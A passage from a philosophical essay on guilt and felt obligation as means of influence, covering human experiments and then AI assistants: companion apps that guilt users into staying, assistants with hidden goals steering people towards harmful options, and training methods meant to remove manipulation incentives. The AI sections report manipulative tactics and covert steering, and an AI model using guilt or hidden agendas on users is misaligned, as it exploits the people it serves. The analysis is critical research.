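The findings support those who say such influence is wrong because it harms the target. They also weaken the common defence that nobody has to give, since people will change their plans for an evening to avoid having to refuse. But people can be made worse off without being wronged, as when they hear that a friend is ill or lose a fair competition. If householders ought to help sick children, some of the $3.80 could be the discomfort of neglecting a duty, and the collector would have done nothing worse than remind them of it. The total also leaves out any benefit to the children. The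 experiments can't show that the collector wronged anyone by knocking. That would take an argument that people are entitled to refuse without being made worse off in this way, like the one Dougherty gives for sex.

The flyer shows that offering people a way out can cost a charity little. Most of the money the charity lost would have come from people who preferred not to give.

A letter is easier to ignore than a collector, but enclosing a gift can make people more likely to donate. In *Gift Exchange in the Field* (2007), Armin Falk describes a charity's mailing of about 10,000 letters asking for donations. A third contained no gift, a third had one postcard with an envelope, and a third had four postcards with envelopes. Children in Bangladesh had painted the pictures on the postcards. Compared with sending no gift, the smaller gift increased the number of donations by 17% and the larger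 one by 75%.

Nozick would say that people who receive unrequested postcards owe the charity nothing. Many people in the experiment didn't behave as though he were right, though this doesn't show that he is wrong. The results also conflict slightly with *You Owe Me*, since limiting the size of the present would have made a large difference here. Perhaps people give a present less weight when they have to reciprocate with their own money. Some of the extra donors may simply have liked the pictures. Falk's results don't show whether the extra donors felt pleased or trapped, because his experiment had nothing like the box on the flyer.

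An average can also hide who gains and who loses. For an experiment in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (2022), Luigi Butera, Robert Metcalfe, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky asked members of a YMCA gym in advance how much they would pay to have their attendance made known to other participants, or to prevent this, for various numbers of visits they might make. Publicity increased attendance, but while members who went often gained from the recognition, those who went little were made worse off.

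This is a reason to be cautious about defending social pressure by its overall benefits, because a scheme can do good in total and still shame people who have done nothing shameful. The members who lose out may include some who were lazy and some who had a sick parent to look after, and attendance records don't distinguish between them.

### How strong the pressure gets

Guilt reliably makes people more compliant. Boster, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance*, combined 47 results and found an average correlation of .26. If half of the people in an experiment felt guilty and half of everyone agreed to a request, that correlation would mean that about 63% of the guilty people agreed, compared with about 37% of the others. This is a substantial effect, but more than a third of the guilty people would still refuse.

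The letters about voting, which the last section discussed as a matter of ethics, come from a real experiment. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer describe it in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, published in 2008. Before a primary election in Michigan in August 2006, they sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 households and none to about 100,000 others:

| What the letter did | Turnout |
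|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
| Urged people to do their civic duty | 31.5% |
| Said researchers would be studying whether they voted | 32.2% |
| Showed the household its own voting record | 34.5% |
| Showed the household's record and the neighbours', and promised an update after the election | 37.8% |

The appeal to duty added less than two percentage points, and the threat of exposure added eight. This counts against the defence that the neighbours letter merely reminds people of a duty they really have. The duty letter gave the same reminder, and most of the extra turnout came from people who needed something more. The result doesn't prove that they voted only out of shame, since some may have taken the list as evidence that their neighbours cared about voting.

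Counting refusals is a poor way to tell whether the harshest letter was coercive. More than three fifths of the people who got it stayed at home, so most of them evidently found the penalty bearable. But in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over so that an experimenter could look through them in another room. Of 103 people, 100 did so, though nobody had threatened them. On Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts this was not coercion, yet the request got far more compliance than a letter threatening to expose people to the whole street.

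Near-universal compliance doesn't refute those accounts or show that a request is coercive, since nearly everyone also passes the salt when asked. The phone results do show that the absence of a threat is weak evidence of a free choice. They support Dougherty more than his critics, because his principle concerns why a person agreed and doesn't require that anyone threatened her.

Sommers and Bohns also described the request to a separate group and asked whether a reasonable person would agree to it. Most thought a reasonable person would refuse. The group also expected to feel freer to refuse than the people who actually received the request said they felt.

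In a second study, the experimenter told people explicitly that they could refuse. This did not significantly reduce compliance or make them feel freer to say no. The box on the doorknob flyer worked much better, presumably because people could tick it with nobody watching. Someone who is told "you can say no" still has to refuse the other person face to face. Ana could sincerely tell Ben that he is free to turn her down without making it much easier for him to do so.

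How much to blame Ana depends partly on the gap between imagining a request and facing one. If people who aren't under pressure regularly misjudge how it feels, Ana may be kind and still ask Ben at the till, in front of a queue, sincerely believing that he would say so if he minded. Most people would make the same mistake, so it isn't the recklessness that Baron describes. It becomes reckless if Ben has covered her last four Saturdays and looked unhappy each time, and she still assumes that his yes means he doesn't mind.

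## Whose aim counts when an AI assistant does the influencing

When Ana asks Ben for something, she can see his face, and a friend can ask her what she was thinking. Suppose instead that Ben spends his evenings talking to an AI assistant. When he types that he is going to bed, it replies that it had been looking forward to their conversation all day. He feels bad and stays another twenty minutes. Kamm's test depends on whether whoever influenced Ben aimed to make him feel bad, but here it isn't obvious whose aim that would be.

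No person writes an AI assistant's individual replies. Its makers train it by having it produce many replies, scoring them, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. If longer sessions score better, replies that reproach users for leaving may become common without anyone at the company having thought about guilt. The aim behind such a reply could then be what the maker wanted, what the scoring rewarded, or what the finished program pursues.

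An AI assistant's aim can differ from its maker's. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Similarly, an assistant whose maker scores it on session length might learn only to answer goodbyes with reproaches. It might then keep doing so with users who leave faster because of it.

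### Does manipulation need a mind?

One response is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Barnhill's definition mentions only what happens to the target, and Allen Wood thinks that even advertising as an institution can manipulate people. *Manipulative machines* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2022) shows why the effect on the target can't be quite enough. In one of its cases, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her.

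They therefore add that a behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. The mud doesn't meet this condition, since its tendency to frighten people doesn't explain why it is on the pavement. But if training favoured the reproachful goodbye because guilty users stay, its effect on users explains why Ben reads it. The condition also fits Manne's Joan, whatever she consciously intends by her presents.

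Kamm's host also meets the condition, since she gives the party partly because it will make her friends feel indebted. This doesn't prove that she manipulates them, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. But anyone who argues that she doesn't manipulate them needs some other reason.

The opposite response is that manipulation requires intention, so a program without intentions can't manipulate anyone. Noggle's early account, which Werner criticises, implies the same, because such a program has no view of its own about what is ideal for Ben. The goodbye may still be bad for him, but he would have to complain about the maker, or about something other than manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many readers will probably dislike both responses.

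It also reports Sven Nyholm's compromise, which is that technologies can exert "manipulation-like" influences. Pepp and colleagues compare such loose talk to saying that a crime scene suggests something, which nobody takes literally. Talking this way may help people predict what a program will do, or decide how to regulate the company behind it. But Pepp and colleagues prefer to ask what we need the concept of manipulation for. If we need it to find and stop repeated sources of bad influence, requiring intention gets in the way, because a regulator can study a program's effects more easily than a person's motives. This is sensible advice for regulators, but it helps Ben less if he minds the thought that somebody set out to manipulate him.

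Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues instead that manipulators are negligent about revealing reasons. He compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Training an assistant on session length fits this description well, since it selects replies only by whether people stay. But negligence seems to require someone who ought to have taken more care. Pepp and colleagues point out that a rock shows no concern for people either. If an assistant is no more capable of concern than a rock, the negligence must be its maker's.

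Klenk also distinguishes manipulating someone from being manipulated. If Iago had been a machine, Othello's suspicions would have been just as bad. On Klenk's account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, regardless of who or what influenced them. Ben's extra twenty minutes could then be manipulated behaviour even if the program manipulates nobody. But someone who agrees with Gibert will ask which of Ben's rights the goodbye infringed.

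The encyclopedia also describes the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. This applies something like Baron's idea of recklessness to the maker, and is probably the most useful answer for Ben, because the maker can read the goodbyes and change the scoring. It works less well when one company trains the program, another adapts it and a third writes its instructions, since each may have taken reasonable care over its own part.

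### A goodbye with the guilt taken out

Computer scientists have tried to define aims precisely enough to train systems not to have them. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced the idea of a control incentive, which a system has over a user's guilt if it can score better by changing that guilt. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the formal definition, under which the incentive exists if the system's best available action would score differently were the user's guilt at the level some other action would have produced. This is possible only if the system's choice affects guilt and guilt affects the score.

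An example with invented numbers shows how this works. An assistant scores a point each time a user says goodbye and then stays. After a plain goodbye 80% of users leave, and after a reproachful one 60% leave. Suppose the reproach works only by making people feel guilty. The table adds two combinations that nobody can observe directly, in which users read one goodbye but feel as guilty as they would after the other:

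| Users who leave | Guilt as after a plain goodbye | Guilt as after a reproach |
|---|---|---|
| They read the plain goodbye | 80% | 60% |
| They read the reproach | 80% | 60% |

With ordinary training, the assistant scores 20 points per 100 users when it says a plain goodbye and 40 when it reproaches them, so it learns to reproach them. If the reproaches caused no extra guilt, its score would fall from 40 to 20, so it has a control incentive over guilt.

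Farquhar and colleagues propose training such a system on a path-specific objective. The maker picks out a "delicate" part of the world, one that is hard to write a good scoring rule for and easy to harm on purpose. The maker then scores each action as if a default action had determined the state of that part. Guilt seems delicate, since nobody knows how to specify the right amount of guilt about ending a chat. If the plain goodbye is the default, only the left-hand column counts. Both goodbyes then score 20, so the assistant has no incentive to choose one over the other, and the maker still has to break the tie.

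The answer changes if the reproach also keeps some users talking out of interest, for example by ending with a question about how Ben's job interview went. Suppose that out of every 100 users, 20 more stay after this reproach than after a plain goodbye, 12 from guilt and 8 because of the question. With guilt held at its default level, 72% leave after the reproach and 80% after the plain goodbye. The assistant therefore still does better with the reproach, and users feel just as guilty as before. Adding the same question to the plain goodbye would also lower its figure to 72%, but the maker has to think of including that option.

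Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method removes the incentive to affect the delicate state, but the system may still affect it while pursuing something else. The method is safe only if the state is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a simulation where a program recommends articles and readers grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the change in readers' tastes without making the recommendations much less accurate. But it didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations caused some change.

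In another of their examples, a person is standing on the short path to an ice cream. An agent gets 10 points for taking the short path and 1 for taking the long one, by which time the ice cream has melted. With ordinary training, the agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, it takes the long path unless the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason.

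Farquhar and colleagues say this is often what we want. It is less reassuring when the influence relies on felt obligation. An assistant trained this way gains nothing by making Ben feel guilty, but it may still gain by using guilt he already has, for instance by asking for a longer chat on evenings when he has apologised for neglecting it. Similarly, kind Ana bought the coffee innocently, but she could still pick Ben for the Saturday shift because he can't say no.

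The method also depends on knowing how users would behave in combinations nobody observes. To estimate this for a single goodbye, the maker would have to measure guilt. For effects that build up over many exchanges, Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments can't provide the estimate without further assumptions, though a good simulation can help.

### Kamm's host in numbers

Removing an effect to see whether the score falls looks a lot like the counterfactual test that Kamm rejects. We can check this by assigning values to the outcomes in her party example. Suppose the fun is worth 10 to the host and cleaning up alone is worth minus 15. The party is then worth 10 if her friends help and minus 5 if they don't, and staying at home is worth 0.

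Without her friends' sense of debt, the value of the party falls from 10 to minus 5, so the host has a control incentive over that sense of debt. If we trained her on a path-specific objective, with staying at home as the default, she would cancel the party. So the method is stricter than Kamm. It stops the host from relying on a feeling that her own party creates, which is what Liao objects to. Farquhar and colleagues say their training can be interpreted as producing an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state, but Kamm would answer that her host never intended to affect it either.

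Ward and colleagues also define intention by a counterfactual, but they ask whether the agent would still act if the effect were guaranteed anyway, rather than whether she would still act without it. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if "guaranteeing that another action" also caused it would make that action just as good as the one she chose. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were sure of getting it anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

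If Kamm's host stayed at home and her friends felt indebted anyway, that would be worth 0 to her, because she would have had no fun. So she doesn't intend them to feel indebted. If she were guaranteed the fun instead, staying at home would be worth 10, and she would have no further reason to hold the party. So she intends only the fun, as Kamm says. Liao's country-club candidate, by contrast, could cancel his party if his friends were going to feel indebted without it.

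This result depends on what else the host could have done. Suppose she could have asked everyone to bring their own food and drink. That party would be just as fun and messy, but nobody would feel indebted or help, so it is worth minus 5. If her friends were guaranteed to feel indebted anyway, it would be worth 10, the same as the party she gave. By this comparison she *does* intend her friends to feel indebted. That seems right if she considered that option and rejected it because it wouldn't get her any help, but wrong if it never occurred to her. Applying the comparison to an assistant requires someone to decide which of the enormous number of other replies it could have written count as alternatives.

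The definition gives a clearer answer for the assistant that reproaches people. In the first version of the goodbye, if users were going to feel guilty anyway, 60% would leave whichever goodbye they read. The plain goodbye would then work just as well, so the assistant intends the guilt. When the reproach includes the question about the interview, guilt is only part of the reason for it. Ward and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent intend several outcomes that together explain what it does. An assistant trained in the ordinary way therefore intends both the guilt and the interest, while one trained with the path-specific objective intends only the interest, although Ben reads the same words and feels just as guilty. The two assistants differ in the same way as scheming Ana and kind Ana.

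Other definitions of intention give different results. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it is trying to influence the matter and that outcome is the best one possible. Ward and colleagues build on this definition but object that it can count an agent as intending something it has no control over. If a video service scores best when a user falls asleep with the app running, the definition implies that the service intends him to fall asleep, even if nothing it shows him affects whether he does.

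They also summarise Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent suitable for algorithms. One is that side effects can be indirectly intended, such as the deaths caused when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. Their own definition leaves out indirect intent. A law that included it might cover Kamm's host, and even kind Ana if she was almost certain that Ben would feel he owed her.

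### Checking a real assistant

A language model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that depends only on behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome, whatever the system does, and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They tried this on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said "banana", but kept hinting if he said "apple".

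A third test shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make one. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

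The same thing could happen with the goodbye. Suppose a tester tells the assistant that Ben already feels terrible about leaving, and it stops reproaching him. The reproach may have been meant to make him feel guilty and is no longer needed, or the assistant's training may make it gentle with anyone who is upset. The tester could avoid mentioning distress by saying instead that Ben has decided to stay, but that only tests whether the reproach was meant to keep him there.

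In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider incentives, covertness and harm as well as intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a fairly undemanding definition of intent, which requires only that a system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition distinguishes a systematic pattern of reproaches from an occasional unlucky phrase. The paper also warns against equating covertness with manipulation, though the two often occur together.

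The more recent *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still relies on covertness, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. Ben can see the reproach, so whether it is manipulative on this definition depends largely on whether he knows that the maker wants longer sessions. The paper tests whether a display that exposes manipulative tactics can protect users, and it measures manipulation by how far their beliefs shift. It draws on a study by Shen and colleagues, who found that assistants with hidden incentives could change users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Belief change is a reasonable measure for bad advice, but it could miss the effect of guilt, because Ben may stay even if his beliefs haven't changed.

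### Three products

Suppose three companies sell assistants that make some users feel bad about leaving. The first trains its assistant on users' ratings, and the assistant is warm because users like warmth. The second trains its assistant the same way, but its subscriptions are profitable only because some people feel too guilty to cancel. The third trains its assistant on how many users stay.

| | Warm because users like it | Maker counts on guilt | Trained on retention |
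|---|---|---|---|
| What is the aim? | Pleasing users | Pleasing users at a profit | Keeping users by whatever works |
| Who relies on guilt? | Nobody | The maker, in its business plan | The training, and perhaps the maker |
| Do users owe the assistant anything? | No | No | No |
| What pressure do they feel? | Reluctance to leave something friendly | The same reluctance | Reproaches as well, if these keep people |

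The warm assistant is the closest to kind Ana, but training on ratings doesn't guarantee innocence. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that directly optimises human feedback can still have an incentive to change people, depending on how much power it has to influence them. If users give higher ratings when they feel needed, training may make the assistant clingy. The maker may be reckless if they see this and are simply pleased with the ratings, but not if they look for it and correct it.

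The maker who counts on guilt resembles Kamm's host, and its users may read the same words as users of the warm assistant. But Kamm's defence of the host doesn't cover this maker, because a subscriber who feels too guilty to cancel is paying for another month he doesn't want, not clearing up a mess he made. The plan would also do badly on the test of open statement, since few people would subscribe if the maker announced that it was relying on guilt to keep them.

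This maker could also easily become more like the third one. Suppose it tries two new versions of the assistant and keeps the one that fewer people cancel, which happens to be the one that makes them feel guiltier. It has then selected for guilt by hand, without training anything on retention. Under Pepp and colleagues' condition, the two makers now differ little, since both assistants talk as they do partly because guilty users stay.

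A company that trains its assistant to retain users may truthfully say that nobody there ever thought about guilt. It is in the position of a shop owner who pays his staff entirely by commission and never asks how they sell so much. Kamm's marks of intention don't show that he wants them to bully customers. But if he hears them do it and leaves the commission unchanged, it is hard to believe that the bullying is no part of his plan. Klenk wouldn't require the company to know about the guilt, because choosing replies only by whether users stay is already careless about their reasons.

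None of these products coerces Ben merely by making him feel guilty, since he can close the window and go to bed. In one way the assistant is easier to resist than Ana, because he doesn't have to work beside it the next afternoon. But the maker can test a goodbye on thousands of people and keep the wording that works best, whereas Ana has only one colleague like Ben to practise on.

### Can Ben owe an assistant anything?

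Klenk mentions in passing that someone might feel grateful to a care robot. People may well feel this way, but it is hard to see what they would owe it. If an assistant has no goodwill toward Ben and gives up nothing for him, it meets neither Seneca's condition of goodwill nor Simmons's condition of sacrifice. Ben also couldn't repay it, because another twenty minutes of his company would do it no good.

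All this assumes that the assistant has no goodwill or interests of its own. Anyone who thinks some AI system has them would have to reconsider the question for that system. Even then, if training selected a reply because it keeps people talking, that reply would be poor evidence of what Ben owed.

Ben should pay the maker for his subscription, and if the people who built the assistant meant well, he may owe them some thanks, but neither debt requires him to stay up late.

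If the user owes the assistant nothing, its maker can't use the best defence people have for appealing to felt obligation, which is that the obligation is real. Ana can sometimes say that she is only reminding Ben of a shift he owes her, and Tom did owe Rosa something for the jam. An assistant that mentions all the evenings it has listened to the user is appealing to a debt that doesn't exist. So if manipulation works by inducing mistakes, as Noggle thinks, the reproachful goodbye is easier to judge than most favours between people, because any guilt towards the assistant is a mistake and we don't have to work out how much would be appropriate.

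An assistant can still mention obligations in some cases. If Ben promised to ring his sister tonight, a reminder appeals to something he owes her. The assistant can also nag him about his exercises if he asked it to. It isn't foolish of him to say goodnight to a program out of habit, and he makes a mistake only if he thinks he has to stay.

A maker could try to correct that mistake by telling users that the assistant doesn't mind when they leave, but removing the reproach would be more reliable. People can feel indebted to a helper they know to be selfish, and Ben may likewise keep feeling guilty after he understands that there is nobody to let down.

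## What AI assistants in use do, and what the rules for them say

Some companion apps answer a goodbye much as Ben's assistant does. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps, then ran experiments to test whether such replies keep people talking, and why. One of the replies they tested was a plain appeal to guilt, so their work bears on felt obligation more directly than most research on AI influence.

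### Goodbyes in companion apps

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the company a goodbye to exploit. In logs from the chatbot Cleverbot, 23% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl". The share was about 12% both on the wellness app Flourish and in an earlier study where people chatted to a companion every day for a week. The share rose with the number of messages, to more than half in some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving.

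For the audit, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers coded the replies by hand. Of the 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, 374 used at least one of six tactics to keep the user in the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, used any of these tactics.

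The 37% in the paper's abstract therefore leaves out Flourish, and it covers much more than guilt. The clearest appeals to guilt are in a category called emotional neglect, where the chatbot implies that leaving will hurt it. This category made up 21% of the 374 replies, or about 8 in 100 goodbyes on the five apps. Demands for an answer were about as common, and complaints that the user was leaving too soon were the most common tactic, at about 13 in 100. Even if all three work through felt obligation, they account for at most 28 in 100 goodbyes.

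The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies wanted users to feel guilty. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy reply may come from a character that a user wrote to be clingy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, developers' instructions or something else produces the replies.

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

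| Jessie's reply | Share of the 374 replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (neutral) | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Begs the user not to leave because it needs them | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Protests that it didn't get an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
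| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, appeared in 3% of the replies, and the experiment did not include it. Some replies combined tactics, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. But the plea, which is closest to Ben's case, had the smallest effect, adding 26 seconds and less than one message on average. The paper's headline claim of a fourteenfold increase comes from the teaser about one more thing.

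### Why people stayed

Afterwards the participants rated how guilty, curious and angry they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then tested whether each feeling explained the extra engagement. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained it for any of the replies. Curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, so angry participants may have quickly sent a sharp answer and left.

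This doesn't show that guilt never keeps people in a chat. The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the researchers had doubted beforehand that such a short acquaintance would produce much guilt. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute chats, but it tested only the teaser, and neither experiment included long-term users.

The guilt questions covered remorse, guilt and wanting to apologise, so they barely measure the feeling that leaving would be rude. The evidence on politeness comes from a separate analysis of 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant wrote at least one more message. Two of the researchers coded what people wrote and could put one conversation in several categories. They found that 42.8% of people replied politely, 30.5% continued out of curiosity, 14.8% objected and 75.4% repeated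 that they were leaving.

After the plea, 54% were polite, 21% objected and 2% were curious. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Another told the chatbot it was about to stop existing and added "lol".

The 43% figure covers only people who kept writing, so it doesn't show that 43% of users stay out of politeness. A polite reply may also be a way of leaving. Someone who writes "take care, but I really have to go" stays just a few seconds longer. Still, these people knew they were talking to software, and many of them softened their exit as they might have for a person.

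In the last experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange from an imaginary app and said what they thought of it. On 100-point scales, the plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 and their intention to speak badly of it from 35 to 62. The teaser raised neither, though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The teaser was therefore one of the least resented tactics, even though it kept people longest. A company that cared only about money would have reason to drop the plea and keep the teaser, and a regulator who waited for complaints would probably hear mostly about the plea.

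### Returning favours to machines

Ana does people a favour and then asks for something, which Jessie never does. Researchers tested a version of Ana's method with computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported that people did more work on a dull task for a computer that had given them useful help than for a different computer. In 2000 Youngme Moon reported that people revealed more about themselves to a computer that had first told them something about itself, such as how rarely anyone used its full speed. People responded this way even though presumably few of them believed they owed a desktop computer anything.

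These effects may no longer hold. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated a related experiment from the 1990s, which had found that people rate a computer more kindly when that computer asks for the rating. She found no such politeness, and suggested that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. Chatbots may have revived the habit, and the replies to Jessie fit that idea. But being polite to a chatbot is a much weaker response than repaying it, and Jessie's case doesn't show that people would give up a Saturday for one.

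### General assistants with a hidden goal

People use general assistants for tasks and advice, so a user who closes one isn't leaving a friend. Researchers who study these assistants usually give them a goal and measure whether users move towards it.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. The participants imagined a situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend, and rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after a conversation with the assistant. The first assistant tried to help. The second had secret instructions to steer people towards one of the harmful options. The third had the same instructions and a list of manipulation strategies, including guilt trips.

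In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial situations, the rate was about 60% with both manipulative assistants. With the helpful assistant it was 35.8% according to the paper's abstract and 28.3% according to its results section, both well below 60%.

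The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of guilt. The third assistant used guilt trips in 5.1% of its replies about emotional problems and 2.4% of those about money. It tried to make people feel good much more often, in 45.8% and 29.8% of replies respectively. The list of strategies also didn't measurably increase the number of harmful choices. The harm came from having an adviser with a secret aim. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful.

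People who scored higher on "normative commitment", meaning they take social norms seriously, made better choices in the emotional situations. Sabour and colleagues connect this trait with reciprocity. If a strong sense of obligation made people easy to manipulate, one would expect the opposite result. But two of the three situations were about friends or work, where a sense of what one owes to others is useful, and the assistant never asked for anything for itself.

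A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), counted appeals to guilt separately. It defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, and treats it as pro tanto harmful even when it fails. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

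Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- pressure to conform
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- making people doubt the sources around them
- making people doubt their own perception

The study found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Guilt was among the three most common cues.

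More cues didn't reliably mean more influence. On policy, about 46% of people who started on the opposite side changed their minds after talking to an assistant that had no manipulative instructions, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. Adding manipulative instructions made no significant difference. Appeals to guilt were associated with less change of belief and had no significant association with signing a petition or giving money.

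This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because Gemini may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the guilt and the failure. To find out, researchers would have to assign the appeals at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with the plea. The comparison with the cards has a different weakness, because some of the assistant's advantage may come simply from having a conversation.

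The guilt cue is also too broad for anyone who thinks it matters whether the target has really done wrong. It covers making someone feel that they have acted badly, or are acting badly by doing nothing, whether or not the feeling is justified. It would include the father in Barnhill's example who tells his daughter to return stolen money. The automated checker was also unreliable on hard cases, agreeing with human readers on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult, though it was correct on 95% of clear examples.

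### Asking for money

Donations seem a better place to look for felt obligation, since some people give at the door only to avoid refusing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants had a text conversation with either Claude or a canvasser, without being told whether their partner was human, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

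People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than those who had chatted about something neutral, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 and could detect no effect from either conversation. If the conversations had created a sense of duty towards the charity, it hadn't measurably lasted.

This study doesn't isolate guilt either. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is much closer to rational persuasion than to a guilt trip. People rated Claude above the canvassers for making them anticipate regret and for drawing them from small commitments to larger ones, both of which can put pressure on someone. But they rated it higher on all seven tactics in the questionnaire, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general feeling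 of having been convinced.

In their other experiments, on political opinions, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. But when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A general assistant's advantage therefore seems to come from making more factual claims than a person can in the same conversation. An assistant that can do this has little need to make people feel guilty. It may still mislead them, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

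### What developers ask of their models

A developer can rule out reproachful goodbyes without waiting for proof that they work. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Under it, Claude may appeal to people's emotions only in ways that are "accurate and relevant", and may not exploit their psychological weaknesses. Claude should treat it as a warning if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude only because it does them good, as a trusted friend does, and not because they feel compelled to.

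A goodbye that claims Claude has been waiting all day fails this standard because the claim is false. Reminding Ben of his promise to ring his sister passes. The advice about disclosure is less useful here because, like the test of open statement, it does not rule out pressure applied openly, so judging these cases depends mainly on the requirement of accuracy.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts more weight on the assistant's aim. The 2025 editions prohibit the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count psychological manipulation as steering. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A guilt-inducing goodbye breaks the first rule if it is meant to prolong the session, and the second if it teaches Ben to stay for the assistant's sake. A warm goodbye breaks neither,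 though months of warmth might still make someone reliant on the assistant without this being visible in any single reply.

Both documents describe what a company is trying to train into its own models. They aren't evidence of what those models do, and they don't bind a companion app that runs on another company's model.

### What the law forbids

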